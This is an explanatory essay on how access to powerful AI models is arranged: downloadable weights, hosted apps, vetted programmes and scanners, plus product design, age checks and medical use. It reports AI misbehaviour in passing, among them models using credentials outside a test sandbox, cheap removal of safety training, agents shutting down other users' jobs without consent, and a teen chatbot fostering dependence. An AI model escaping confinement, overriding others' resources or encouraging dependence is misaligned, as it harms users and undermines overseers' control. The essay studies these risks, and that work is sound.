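# Access to powerful AI: who may use it, in what settings and for what purposes

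## What is being decided when a powerful AI model is deployed?

An AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, which a developer produces by training on data. A computer that holds the weights can turn an input, such as a question or a page of code, into an output. Deployment means putting a model to use, whether by the public, chosen customers or the developer's own staff. Whoever controls a powerful model has to decide on what terms other people may use it. AI companies, researchers and governments have argued about those terms since at least 2019. The debate has intensified as models have gained dual-use capabilities, which can be used both to protect and to harm.

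Most of the public debate is about whether a supplier should publish a model's weights for anyone to download ("open") or keep them private ("closed"). The supplier makes several other choices at the same time, which are easier to see by looking at a single model.

### One model, five arrangements

Suppose a company has trained a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. This ability comes up often because the same finding can help someone repair a flaw or break in through it. The company can change who may use the model, in what settings and for what purposes, without changing the model's weights.

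The company could publish the weights. Anyone with enough hardware could then run the model in private, though large models need a lot of hardware. Anyone could also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on new examples to change its behaviour. A bank might fine-tune the model on its own in-house programming language. Other people fine-tune models to remove the refusals that developers train into them, and this is cheap. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing.

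The company could instead keep the weights on its own machines and offer the public a chat app. This is called hosted access, because users exchange text with the model but never have a copy of it. The company can put safeguards between the user and the model, often a classifier, which is a smaller AI system that flags or blocks risky requests and answers. A user could then get an explanation of why a login page is insecure but be refused a working break-in tool.

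A developer interface (API) is also hosted access, but a customer's software sends the requests. The customer might use the model to build a tutor or an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running code). That agent could work through ten thousand files overnight. The company hosting the model sees every request but often doesn't know who is behind it.

The company could also lift the refusals for security teams whose identity and purpose it has checked. These teams could then ask for exploits, which would be unavailable in the chat app. An exploit is attack code that proves a flaw is real. OpenAI runs such a programme, called Trusted Access for Cyber.

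Finally, the company could sell a scanning service. The customer connects code it owns and receives a list of flaws the model finds, but cannot type requests to the model. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began running its security scanner on Claude Mythos 5, a model it otherwise reserved for a small group of defenders. Each finding comes with a category, ratings for confidence and severity, and a suggested fix that a human must approve. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user can steer the model directly, so a user who receives only patches or alerts poses much less risk.

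That reasoning seems right, but it depends heavily on whose code is submitted, because a list of flaws in somebody else's software is what an attacker wants. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits* reports that customers must connect the repositories (code stores) they authorise Claude to assess. Controlling a repository does not prove that a customer owns the software, since anyone can copy an open-source project into their own repository.

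### Four choices inside one

The five arrangements differ along four lines: who has access, through what product, in what setting and for what purpose.

The chat app and the programme for checked security teams are both hosted, and both may offer an open text box, but they differ in who can use them. A firm that has passed no check may use the scanning service, unlike the security programme, because the service leaves little room to use the model for anything else. A narrow product can therefore substitute for a thorough check on the user, and vice versa.

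Setting means where the model works, above all which systems it can access. A security team might let the model attack a sealed-off copy of a hospital's network as a drill, but if the team used the same model on the live network, a mistake could shut down the admissions desk.

Purpose is the hardest of the four to observe. A security tester under contract and a criminal hacker may type identical commands, and the text doesn't show whether the system's owner has consented. Suppliers therefore rely on rules and on what users declare. According to *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022), OpenAI generally allowed its earlier model GPT-3 to be used for extracting keywords from a passage, forbade its use for spam, and judged social media posts case by case.

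The labels "open" and "closed" obscure these distinctions. Four of the five arrangements count as closed, though one lets any member of the public question the model and another returns only a list of bugs. Publishing the weights settles all four questions at once by making the model available to anyone, in any product, in any setting and for any purpose. A licence can forbid some uses, but the publisher cannot monitor for them.

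The arrangements also differ in what the supplier can still do after the first day. The table sets out the main levers.

| Arrangement | Monitoring | Rate limits | Updates | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | None | None | New versions only; old copies keep working | None for copies already made |
| Public chat app | All conversations | Per account | Immediate, for everyone | One account or the whole service |
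| Developer interface | All requests, but often not the end user | Per customer | Immediate, for every product built on the model | One customer or the whole service |
| Full ability for checked teams | All requests, tied to a known organisation | Per organisation | Immediate | One organisation or the whole programme |
| Scanning service | The code submitted and the findings returned | Per customer or per scan | Immediate | One customer or the whole service |

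A supplier can do these things but does not always do them. Monitoring requires records, which business customers often don't want kept. When Anthropic launched its strongest models in June 2026, it began requiring that all traffic on them be available to it for 30 days so that it could look for attacks spread over many requests. It also suspended everyone's access to those models soon after launch and later restored it, which would have been impossible if users had downloaded the models.

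A rival can also copy abilities from a hosted model by sending it many questions and training a new model on the answers, a practice known as distillation. The new model need not have any of the original safeguards. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic says this happens to Claude on an industrial scale. The lower four rows of the table therefore describe control over the model itself, and somewhat less control over what the model can do.

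### How the vocabulary developed

At the start of 2019, AI researchers usually published their trained models. That February, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote coherent paragraphs, but released only the smallest version. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that OpenAI feared people would use the model to generate fake news, impersonate others by email and automate abuse on social media. The February version had 124 million parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), and OpenAI followed it with versions of 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. This approach, called staged release, widens access in steps and leaves time between them to look for harm.

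Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described academic language researchers' reaction to OpenAI holding back GPT-2 as largely negative. They complained that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to hold it back except to attract the media.

OpenAI used the time to give four research institutions early access, under a legal agreement or through a secure interface. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10, and the scores were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI counted the small difference between the last two as a reason to release the largest. A centre on extremism at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on material from four ideologies and showed that it could produce propaganda for each. OpenAI's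 own detector caught about 95% of the largest model's text, but OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would need an accuracy of 99.9% or more. The company found people discussing misuse for spam and phishing, but no evidence that anyone had built anything.

That last finding is hard to interpret, because one would expect nine months without visible misuse whether staging had worked or GPT-2 had never been dangerous. Solaiman and colleagues mostly watched public forums, and they acknowledged that state-backed groups are much harder to see. Other groups were also building similar models. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a model more than five times as large. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that secrecy could not be the strategy from then on, because motivated people could reproduce the results.

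Staged release bought some time, as intended. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report on general-purpose models, says the hope was to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. It also suggests that a neutral board should choose who gets early access, since auditors chosen by the developer may worry about losing that access if they publish something unflattering.

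Shevlane had a different complaint about GPT-2, which was that limiting a model's size is a crude way to prevent misuse. A smaller model is worse at writing fake news, but it is also worse at everything else, and the developer can't control how people use it once the file is released. He saw this as a general problem with choosing which information to publish, because no partial disclosure tells people enough for the good uses but too little for the bad ones. For example, Microsoft researchers worried about offensive output from their chatbot DialoGPT, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users who found a substitute for the code online had the complete system, while the others couldn't generate any text.

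Shevlane's alternative, structured access, starts from the fact that a model is both information and a tool. A supplier can let people use the tool without giving them the information. This requires two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may do what with the model, while modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering or rebuilding it to escape the use controls. Either kind is of little value alone, because somebody with the weights can train away even a carefully trained refusal. Shevlane thought that controls on software running on the user's own machine, such as encrypted weights, were possible but difficult, and he treated hosting as the standard case.

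*Sharing Powerful AI Models*, a plainer summary of the idea, connects it to the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that by the time a technology's effects are apparent, they are already irreversible. A supplier who can withdraw a model after release can partly avoid this problem.

An obvious objection to structured access is that it gives a lot of power to AI developers, who also want to sell things. Shevlane gave two answers. The first is that governments or independent bodies could set the rules that developers apply. The second is that free availability spreads power less than people suppose. It lets each user use the technology but gives them no say over how others use it, and the largest gains may go to those who already have money, data or legal authority. An employee, for example, cannot simply turn a surveillance system on their boss. I think the second answer is the stronger one only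 where the technology rewards existing authority, since a model that finds software flaws also helps a volunteer who maintains free software. The first answer relies on an institution that would still have to be built.

Irene Solaiman, who led the GPT-2 report and later moved to the AI company Hugging Face, described a scale of six levels of release in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023): fully closed, gradual or staged release, hosted access through a simple interface, access through a cloud service or API, downloadable, and fully open, where even the training data is public. More open release makes outside audits and research easier but risk harder to control. Solaiman also found that after GPT-2 the large companies had moved towards closed release, while the most open systems came from groups founded on openness.

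The gradient is a clear improvement on a two-way choice, but it puts different kinds of decision on a single scale. Staged release, for example, is a timetable that a supplier can apply to an app or to downloads. Solaiman treats gating (choosing who gets access) as a separate decision from hosting, and warns that gated downloads are unreliable because recipients pass files on. Timetables can also fail. The weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its developer first offered a hosted version.

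### Three tiers, and somebody else to assign them

Shevlane and Solaiman both describe decisions that a developer makes. Toh and Jain instead propose three tiers of access, with public bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, deciding which tier each system belongs in.

Tier 1, AI for Learning, contains deliberately limited systems for students, teachers and curious people. Open weights and anonymous use are allowed. Tier 2, AI for Exploration, is for research and business, and requires registration, identity checks and usage records. These requirements become stricter as the systems become more capable. Tier 3 contains the most capable systems. Only vetted organisations get access, every use is recorded, and nobody can download the weights.

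An assessor would score a system on four axes: its capability $C$, its autonomy $A$, the consequences of failure in its domain $D$, and its declared use and demonstrated safety $S$. Each axis points to a tier, and the highest one wins:

$$T = \max\{T_C(C),\ T_A(A),\ T_D(D),\ T_S(S)\}$$

Autonomy has its own scale, from 0 for a system that only answers prompts to 4 for one that can acquire resources or copy itself into sub-agents. Levels 3 and 4 push a system towards Tier 3 even if its ability alone would put it in Tier 2. Because the rule assigns the highest tier indicated, a harmless purpose can never lower a system's tier. If a company offered the flaw-finding model as a classroom aid, its hacking ability would still put it in Tier 3, even though its declared use alone would put it in Tier 1.

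A second formula caps the breadth of access, $X$, which runs from 0 (nobody) to 1 (anonymous download by anyone):

$$X \leq B(C, A, D, S)$$

The cap $B$ must not rise as capability, autonomy or consequence increases, and must not fall as demonstrated safety improves. It reaches zero at a maximum capability, above which Toh and Jain think nobody should build or deploy a system. These conditions fix only the direction of each effect. The actual disagreement is over how far access should narrow for a given gain in capability, and an assessor would have to supply that number.

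The case for public bodies is that developers' grading of themselves is fast but unverified, while statutory thresholds carry authority but are slow and coarse. Toh and Jain prefer an independent evaluator, with an international standards body publishing the criteria. They concede that the science of evaluation is young, that restricting the top tier concentrates ability among fewer people, and that weights will leak or appear in countries that do not take part.

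The maximum rule is also hard to reconcile with the chat app. Strong safeguards cannot lower a tier set by capability, so a frontier model that refuses harmful requests well would seem to stay in Tier 3, closed to the general public. Its tier depends largely on whether the evaluator tests the model with its safeguards on or off, which the proposal does not specify.

### Which harms access limits can reach

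Limits on access work best against misuse, where a person sets out to do harm. A criminal who can't use the flaw-finding model has to find the flaws some other way.

Even a well-meaning user can cause an accident with a powerful model. Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 test scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to confine a program, and most of the tasks could be solved only by getting out. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. These rates fell because the model changed, and checking customers' identities would not affect them. The choice of product and setting can help, however. If a person must approve a scanner's patches, they may catch a bad one, and a sealed test network limits the damage an escape can do.

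Other harms affect society at large, though no single user intends or causes them. Solaiman lists systems that work worse for some groups than for others, and the concentration of power in a few rich companies. Restricting access may not reduce these harms, and can concentrate power further. If only large firms had the flaw-finding model, small firms' software could become the easier target even if no one at the large firms did anything wrong. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* goes further and argues that release does not obviously fuel the most powerful of the harms it considers.

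### Late 2026: one model, sold twice

The leading American companies now make the four choices separately. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI offered vetted defenders a more permissive version of its model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Next Web, the two versions use the same underlying model, but the standard one completed 1.5% of requests for offensive work, such as bypassing a login or chaining several flaws into one attack, while the version for defenders completed 95.0%. OpenAI released its next model, GPT-6 Astra, to the public with defensive tasks such as code review allowed and exploit creation blocked; Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that trusted users will eventually get more access.

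Anthropic does much the same with Claude, whose public version is Fable 5.2 and whose restricted version is Mythos 5.2. By November 2026 it was running four of the five arrangements on a single underlying model: a public app, a developer interface, a programme for checked organisations, and a scanner that business customers could use without passing the check. It did not offer the model for download.

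## Why can one model be safe in one product and harmful in another?

Anthropic can sell one model in four ways because a model does very little by itself. The company that builds a product around it largely decides what the model is given and how its output is used. A homework tutor shows the output to a student as text, while an agent that manages a firm's servers may run it as a command that deletes a database.

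### Instructions, memory and persona

Most products include system instructions, text that the supplier or its customer places before whatever the user types. The model processes this text with every request, so the instructions can keep an AI tutor to schoolwork or make a chatbot send voters to their election office. Bad instructions can make a product harmful, for example by telling a sales bot never to discourage a purchase. Customers who use the developer interface usually have to write their own instructions.

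Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, a nonprofit and Anthropic disagreed over whether tests run through a developer interface reflect what users see on the website. The nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), was putting voters' questions to seven chatbots. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reported that 13.9% of October's answers about voting logistics were wrong or out of date. The rate on voting questions was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. In one case Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. Anthropic replied that IFPG had done part of its testing through the developer interface, where some of Claude's key safeguards may not have been active. IFPG answered that it had separately compared Claude's responses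 through the developer interface and the website and found them comparable, though this comparison was internal and so carries less weight than a published one would.

Meta raised the same objection in 2024, when testers found that its Llama 2 model gave voters false information. CBS News' *AI chatbots are serving up wildly inaccurate election information, new study says* reported that Meta put the same prompts to its consumer app, Meta AI, and most of the responses directed users to state election authorities. In Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, the testers acknowledged that the app may differ from the interfaces they tested, but pointed out that developers build apps on these interfaces, so voters may be using them without knowing it. The objection is only a partial defence, because the supplier's own app may be fine while other companies' products give voters worse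 answers from the same model.

Memory is a record of earlier conversations that a product later adds to the model's input. It can reduce harm, because a user who mentioned an eating disorder in March may get a more careful answer about dieting in May. But memory also lets a chatbot continue a relationship from the night before, which can make a lonely person more dependent on the chatbot. OpenAI lets parents control the memory feature on a teenager's account, according to its *Our approach to age prediction* (2026).

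A persona is a name, character or manner that the instructions give the model. It makes a language tutor more pleasant to practise with, but it can also lead people to trust the product as they would a friend. OpenAI said its product for teenagers should not claim to be a teen's friend. When testers told it that their other friends thought they talked to it too much, it answered, "You don't have to stop talking to me." NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) quotes the psychologist Mitch Prinstein, who was not involved in the test, as saying that humanlike language and names are bad for children and probably for adults too.

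The length of a conversation matters because the model computes each reply from everything written so far. As a chat grows, the user's messages and the model's own earlier concessions make up more of the input, and the supplier's instructions make up less. OpenAI has acknowledged that long conversations can become unpredictable, as the chief executive of the chatbot company Character.AI pointed out to Mashable. Answers can also change within a short exchange. When NPR asked five chatbots whom to vote for in New York, all five declined at first. After two or three prompts, including one saying that the user was in a hurry, every chatbot except Gemini produced a list of candidates. A test with only one prompt per chatbot would have recorded five refusals.

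### Tools and permissions

A tool connects the model's output to something outside the chat, such as a browser or a payment system. A permission sets what the model may do with that tool without anyone's approval. Taking both away removes many ways to cause harm. *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, an engineer's essay, says that it doesn't matter how clever a model is if the system can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". But a short list of outputs is safe only if little depends on them, since a hospital program that can output only "treat" or "discharge" could still kill somebody.

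In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) measured the effect of a single permission. They gave each person in a group of 4, 8 or 16 an AI assistant, and all the assistants edited one shared food order or lodging booking. One person made a particular request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The request was sent to the assistant that finalised the order in at least 94% of runs, but it had reached that assistant's input by checkout in only 47% to 67%, because the assistants often checked out before reading their messages.

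Paliskara and colleagues then reran the failed runs of two Claude models. With nothing changed, the assistants honoured the request in 45.5% of Opus 5's reruns and 30.3% of Sonnet 5's. When the platform blocked checkout until the assistant had read its messages, the figures rose to 73.1% and 62.3%. Allowing only a lead assistant to check out made almost no difference, presumably because the lead could also check out too early. In a separate test, written rules against checking out early and overriding other people's choices helped somewhat, but the assistants kept overriding each other. Permissions are often the more reliable control because a software block doesn't depend on the model following it.

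### Several agents at once

Developers increasingly split large jobs among agents that work in parallel. Even if each agent runs on a model that passed safety tests when tested alone, the team can behave worse than a single agent would.

In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues gave the same software task either to one agent or to a team of nine, with a project manager and eight coders. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. These goals conflict by design, so the agents had to choose which one to sacrifice. Treatment costs $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, so a program that caught 27 of them and treated nobody else would still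 cost $1,445 per patient.

Programs built by teams of AI agents missed more sepsis patients than those built by a single agent. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the team's program detected sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower, missing about 16 more patients out of 28. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On another task, a news recommender that had to trade page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or even from tests of the same team on a different job.

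Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to somebody else. Each coder had one module to write. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, so they were less likely to notice that it was missing patients, and those that did notice were less likely to fix it. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. After the researchers controlled for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and attempted a fix, the difference fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. These are correlations between behaviours in the same run, so they can't prove the cause. On the recommender, these behaviours consistently accounted for the gap with only one model.

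The tests of remedies are better evidence, because the researchers chose which teams received them. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change anyone's files, usually helped. Adding a written safety specification from the manager made the improvement more reliable, and on the sepsis task this combination brought teams back to the single agent's level. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. Developers normally want an agent to stay within its assigned task, and an agent that exceeds its task can cause accidents of its own. The study covered only Claude models.

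The agents in those teams shared a goal. Paliskara and colleagues studied agents that each serve a different user, and compared them with one agent serving everybody. They used 77 scenarios and up to five models from three companies. The table shows results for the two Claude models in three of the four environments. The computing and code figures are percentages of the best achievable value. The clinic figures are the percentage of urgent patients who were booked in time, counting only those where the patient they displaced got a new appointment.

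| Shared resource | Opus 5, one agent per user | Opus 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one agent per user | Sonnet 5, one agent for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Queue for merging code before a deadline | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic calendar | 70.5% | 84.3% | 65.3% | 74.2% |

The causes differed between environments. In the computing task, many agents did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four agents to sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents shut down or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. In the clinic, GPT-5.6 Sol's teams succeeded 92.8% of the time when each patient gave all the facts in one call, but only 56.9% when the facts arrived over several calls. A single agent handling every caller still succeeded 92.6%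 of the time when the facts arrived over several calls.

Instructions worked well in the clinic but not in the shared orders. Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to insist on a same-day booking, to use information that arrived through other callers and to book before ending the call. Opus 5's teams rose to 95.3%, above the single agent without those instructions. Most of these failures are only poor service, but a missed urgent appointment is also dangerous. Using a single agent for everyone isn't always possible, since people who share a calendar may have bought their assistants from different companies.

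### When the user is a child

A product can also be acceptable for one audience and harmful for another. Companion chatbots are the main example. They combine a persona, memory and long, open-ended conversation to keep a relationship going. An adult may treat the conversation as interactive fiction, while a 13-year-old in distress may take it as advice from a friend who won't tell anyone.

Character.AI, where users chat with invented characters, faced several lawsuits from families who said it had endangered their children. Fortune (2025) reported that in October 2025 the company announced it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November and limit it to two hours a day until then. Teenagers could still make videos and stories with the characters. Like Anthropic when it decided to sell a scanner without a text box, Character.AI kept the technology and removed the form of use that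 worried people. Its chief executive denied that the company was responding to specific safety concerns, and cited unanswered questions about how long-term chatbot use affects teenagers. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported that child-safety advocates praised the move, but that it raised questions about how the company would verify ages.

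California's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect in January 2026 and regulates products regardless of which model they use. It covers systems that respond in a humanlike way, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. It does not cover bots used only for customer service. Operators must make clear that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a procedure for responding to talk of suicide. When they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit content. People harmed by a violation can sue. Operators have little reason under the law to find out whether a user is a minor, because the extra duties apply only when they know.

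General assistants are harder to classify because people use them as companions even though companies sell them for other purposes. OpenAI responded with a separate mode for teenagers. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (August 2026), the company automatically places users in this mode if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18.

Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that campaigns for children's safety online, tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch and advised teenagers not to use it. ChatGPT refused sexual role-play. But on prompts that child psychiatrists said called for a crisis response, it gave a hotline number 33% of the time before the launch and 23% after, according to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*. The testers also linked a dozen teen accounts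 to parent accounts and wrote about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders for up to an hour, but no parent received an alert.

OpenAI disputes the method. It told Marketplace that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls became active, which takes several hours after accounts are linked (*ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds*, 2026). That is a serious objection to the finding about alerts. It doesn't explain the drop in hotline referrals, which don't depend on a linked parent. But the drop was measured by comparing two dates, so other changes to ChatGPT could have caused it instead of the new mode.

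### How a supplier estimates age

Any rule for minors depends on knowing who is a minor, and a stated date of birth is easy to fake. OpenAI therefore runs a model that predicts age from how long the account has existed, when and how the person uses it, what topics come up and what age the person gave. If the prediction is uncertain, OpenAI applies the teen restrictions. An adult placed in teen mode can appeal by submitting a live selfie or a government ID to Persona, an identity-checking company. Character.AI combines its own model with outside tools such as Persona.

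ChatGPT's age-prediction system mistakes some adults for minors and some minors for adults. It treated about 12% of minors as adults, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised by The Decoder. ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week, so at that rate about 12 million of them would get the adult product. The figure emerged during a dispute over a planned "adult mode" with erotic content. OpenAI's own wellbeing advisers unanimously opposed the mode, and the company then postponed it. The 12% figure predates ChatGPT for Teens, and the rate may have changed since.

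In a later test, Common Sense Media's staff sent 982 prompts over a week from accounts registered to adults. The prompts mentioned homework, puberty and middle school, and sometimes stated outright that the user was 13. The Indian Express' *ChatGPT for Teens an 'unacceptable risk' to young users* reports that ChatGPT acknowledged those ages in its replies but never moved the accounts into teen mode. The system relies on patterns over time, and a week of scripted prompts may not resemble a teenager's normal use, but a plain statement of age should be the easiest signal to detect.

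The system can also wrongly restrict adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* described adults stuck in teen mode who resented having to hand over more personal details to get out. OpenAI's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, says the prediction "is not perfect" but gives no error rate. Even a low rate would affect many people, because most users are adults. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 users are minors, and the system misses 12 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. It would then restrict 88 minors and 45 adults, so about a third of the people in teen mode would be adults. A more cautious system would catch more minors but also restrict more adults.

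The checks also reduce users' privacy. OpenAI says that Persona deletes selfies and IDs within seven days and that OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age prediction. Users have to trust both companies on this. Predicting age also requires analysing all users' habits, including adults'. In *Building towards age prediction* (2025), OpenAI says it puts teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom when they conflict.

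### The states' lawsuits

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in state court. Florida had brought the first such case in June. The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI* reports that the states' central allegation is that OpenAI built ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it, and that this design leads it to reinforce delusions and encourage dangerous behaviour. They also say the company misled the public about safety, including for children under 13. The states rely mainly on consumer protection law, which concerns what a company sells and what it tells buyers, so they don't need to prove that the underlying model is dangerous in every use.

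According to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026), OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had introduced age-specific protections and would keep improving them. The spokesperson also said that no system is perfect and that OpenAI wanted to work with states on "realistic" policies for the whole industry. Many of the alleged events may predate the teen mode. The states reply that adding safeguards doesn't show the product is now safe enough. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

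Most of the remedies the states seek concern the product, such as changes to how ChatGPT treats young users. One addresses a worry about models themselves, which changes to a chat app's age settings would not resolve. The states want courts to bar OpenAI from developing AI that can improve itself unless the company shows that the AI is aligned with human values.

### Is safety a property of the model?

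In AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that, with a few exceptions, asking whether a model is safe makes no sense without specifying where and how people will use it. Their main example is phishing. A phishing email may say only that a deadline is close and that the reader should open a link. The harmful part is the page behind the link. The model has no access to that page, so it could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all.

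Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model. Email scanners can check the links in messages. A supplier can review an account's whole history later, which is easier than judging each request as it arrives. They make exceptions for outputs that are harmful whatever anyone does with them, such as sexual images of children, and say their argument applies less strongly to accidents.

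The experiments with teams suggest that the argument applies to some accidents too, since nobody in them meant harm and the same model behaved differently once its work was divided. The age tests weaken a different part of the argument, because the user had said "13" and ChatGPT failed to act on it, even though that was all the context it needed. Suppliers can often give a system more context, through age checks, identity checks or proof of who owns some code, so that it can make distinctions that the model alone could not.

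Cullen O'Keefe's reply, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), accepts much of this but rejects the blanket rule. O'Keefe argues that some safety measures work best in the model and others in the product, so people have to decide case by case. Models have since become better at hacking, which strengthens that argument. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor cited an analysis which found that open models added little risk in automated vulnerability detection. Two years later, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, engineers could leave Claude Mythos Preview running overnight and wake up to a complete, working exploit, and Anthropic limited the model to a few dozen organisations. A working exploit needs only an unpatched target to do harm, without the malicious page and careless reader that a phishing email requires.

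Even such a model can be safe in some products, such as Anthropic's scanner, which runs on the later Mythos 5. The model's abilities determine the worst harm it could do, and the product determines how much of that harm a user could cause, as long as the supplier keeps control of the weights.

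## How does the setting of use change what is acceptable?

The same product can be fine in one workplace and dangerous in another, even with the same error rate. Suppose an AI tool turns speech into written notes and gets something important wrong in 2% of them. That rate is acceptable for a school newsletter, because the usual result is a wrong date for the cake sale and the editor can print a correction. On a hospital ward, the mistake might be a tenfold overdose, which nobody can undo once the nurse has given it.

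A rough formula shows what else matters besides the error rate $p$. Let $c$ be the share of errors that somebody catches in time, and $s$ the average harm done by an error that gets through. The expected harm per use is then

$$H = p(1-c)s$$

If a tool makes 200 mistakes on a ward and a pharmacist catches 90% of them, 20 get through. Making the tool ten times more accurate would have the same effect. The user's skill therefore matters. A pharmacist would query a strange dose, but a relative caring for the patient at home might not. Irreversible actions are riskier because someone has to catch the error beforehand and nobody can repair the damage later.

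A human check can also be weaker than it looks. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports both effects, so even doctors don't reliably catch the AI's mistakes.

An overall error rate also doesn't show which mistakes a system makes. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), researchers sent chatbots messages at four levels of urgency. In one set of 112 replies, OpenAI's GPT-5 chose the right level only 45.5% of the time, but it recognised all 28 emergencies and mostly erred by rating cases as too urgent. Researchers at Mount Sinai found a more worrying pattern in ChatGPT Health, a feature OpenAI launched in January 2026. It gave advice that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies, according to KIOS's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026). OpenAI replied that the test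 did not represent how people use ChatGPT. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* points out that underrating an emergency can be fatal, while overrating a minor complaint mainly adds to the demand for care. A crisis line might therefore accept GPT-5's errors, though a crowded emergency department would have more reason to object.

### When members of the public ask for medical advice

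The best evidence on the user's skill comes from a randomised trial of 1,298 UK adults. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave each person one or two of ten invented medical scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. Participants had to name the conditions they had considered and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a chatbot running on one of GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

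When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

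| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | Named one while talking to a participant | Chose the right action, given the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Many participants left out important symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only partial information, and the person added more symptoms later in only seven of those. Participants also often failed to pick a relevant condition when the chatbot mentioned one. The chatbots suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34% of the suggestions were correct.

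Small differences in wording also affected the chatbot's advice. According to Newsmax's *Study* (2026), one participant with the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage described the "worst headache ever", and the chatbot advised going to hospital. Another described a "terrible" headache, and the chatbot recommended lying down in a dark room.

The results for choosing an action are less dramatic than the headline figures. The models chose the wrong action in almost half of cases even when given every fact, so better conversations alone would not have made their advice reliable.

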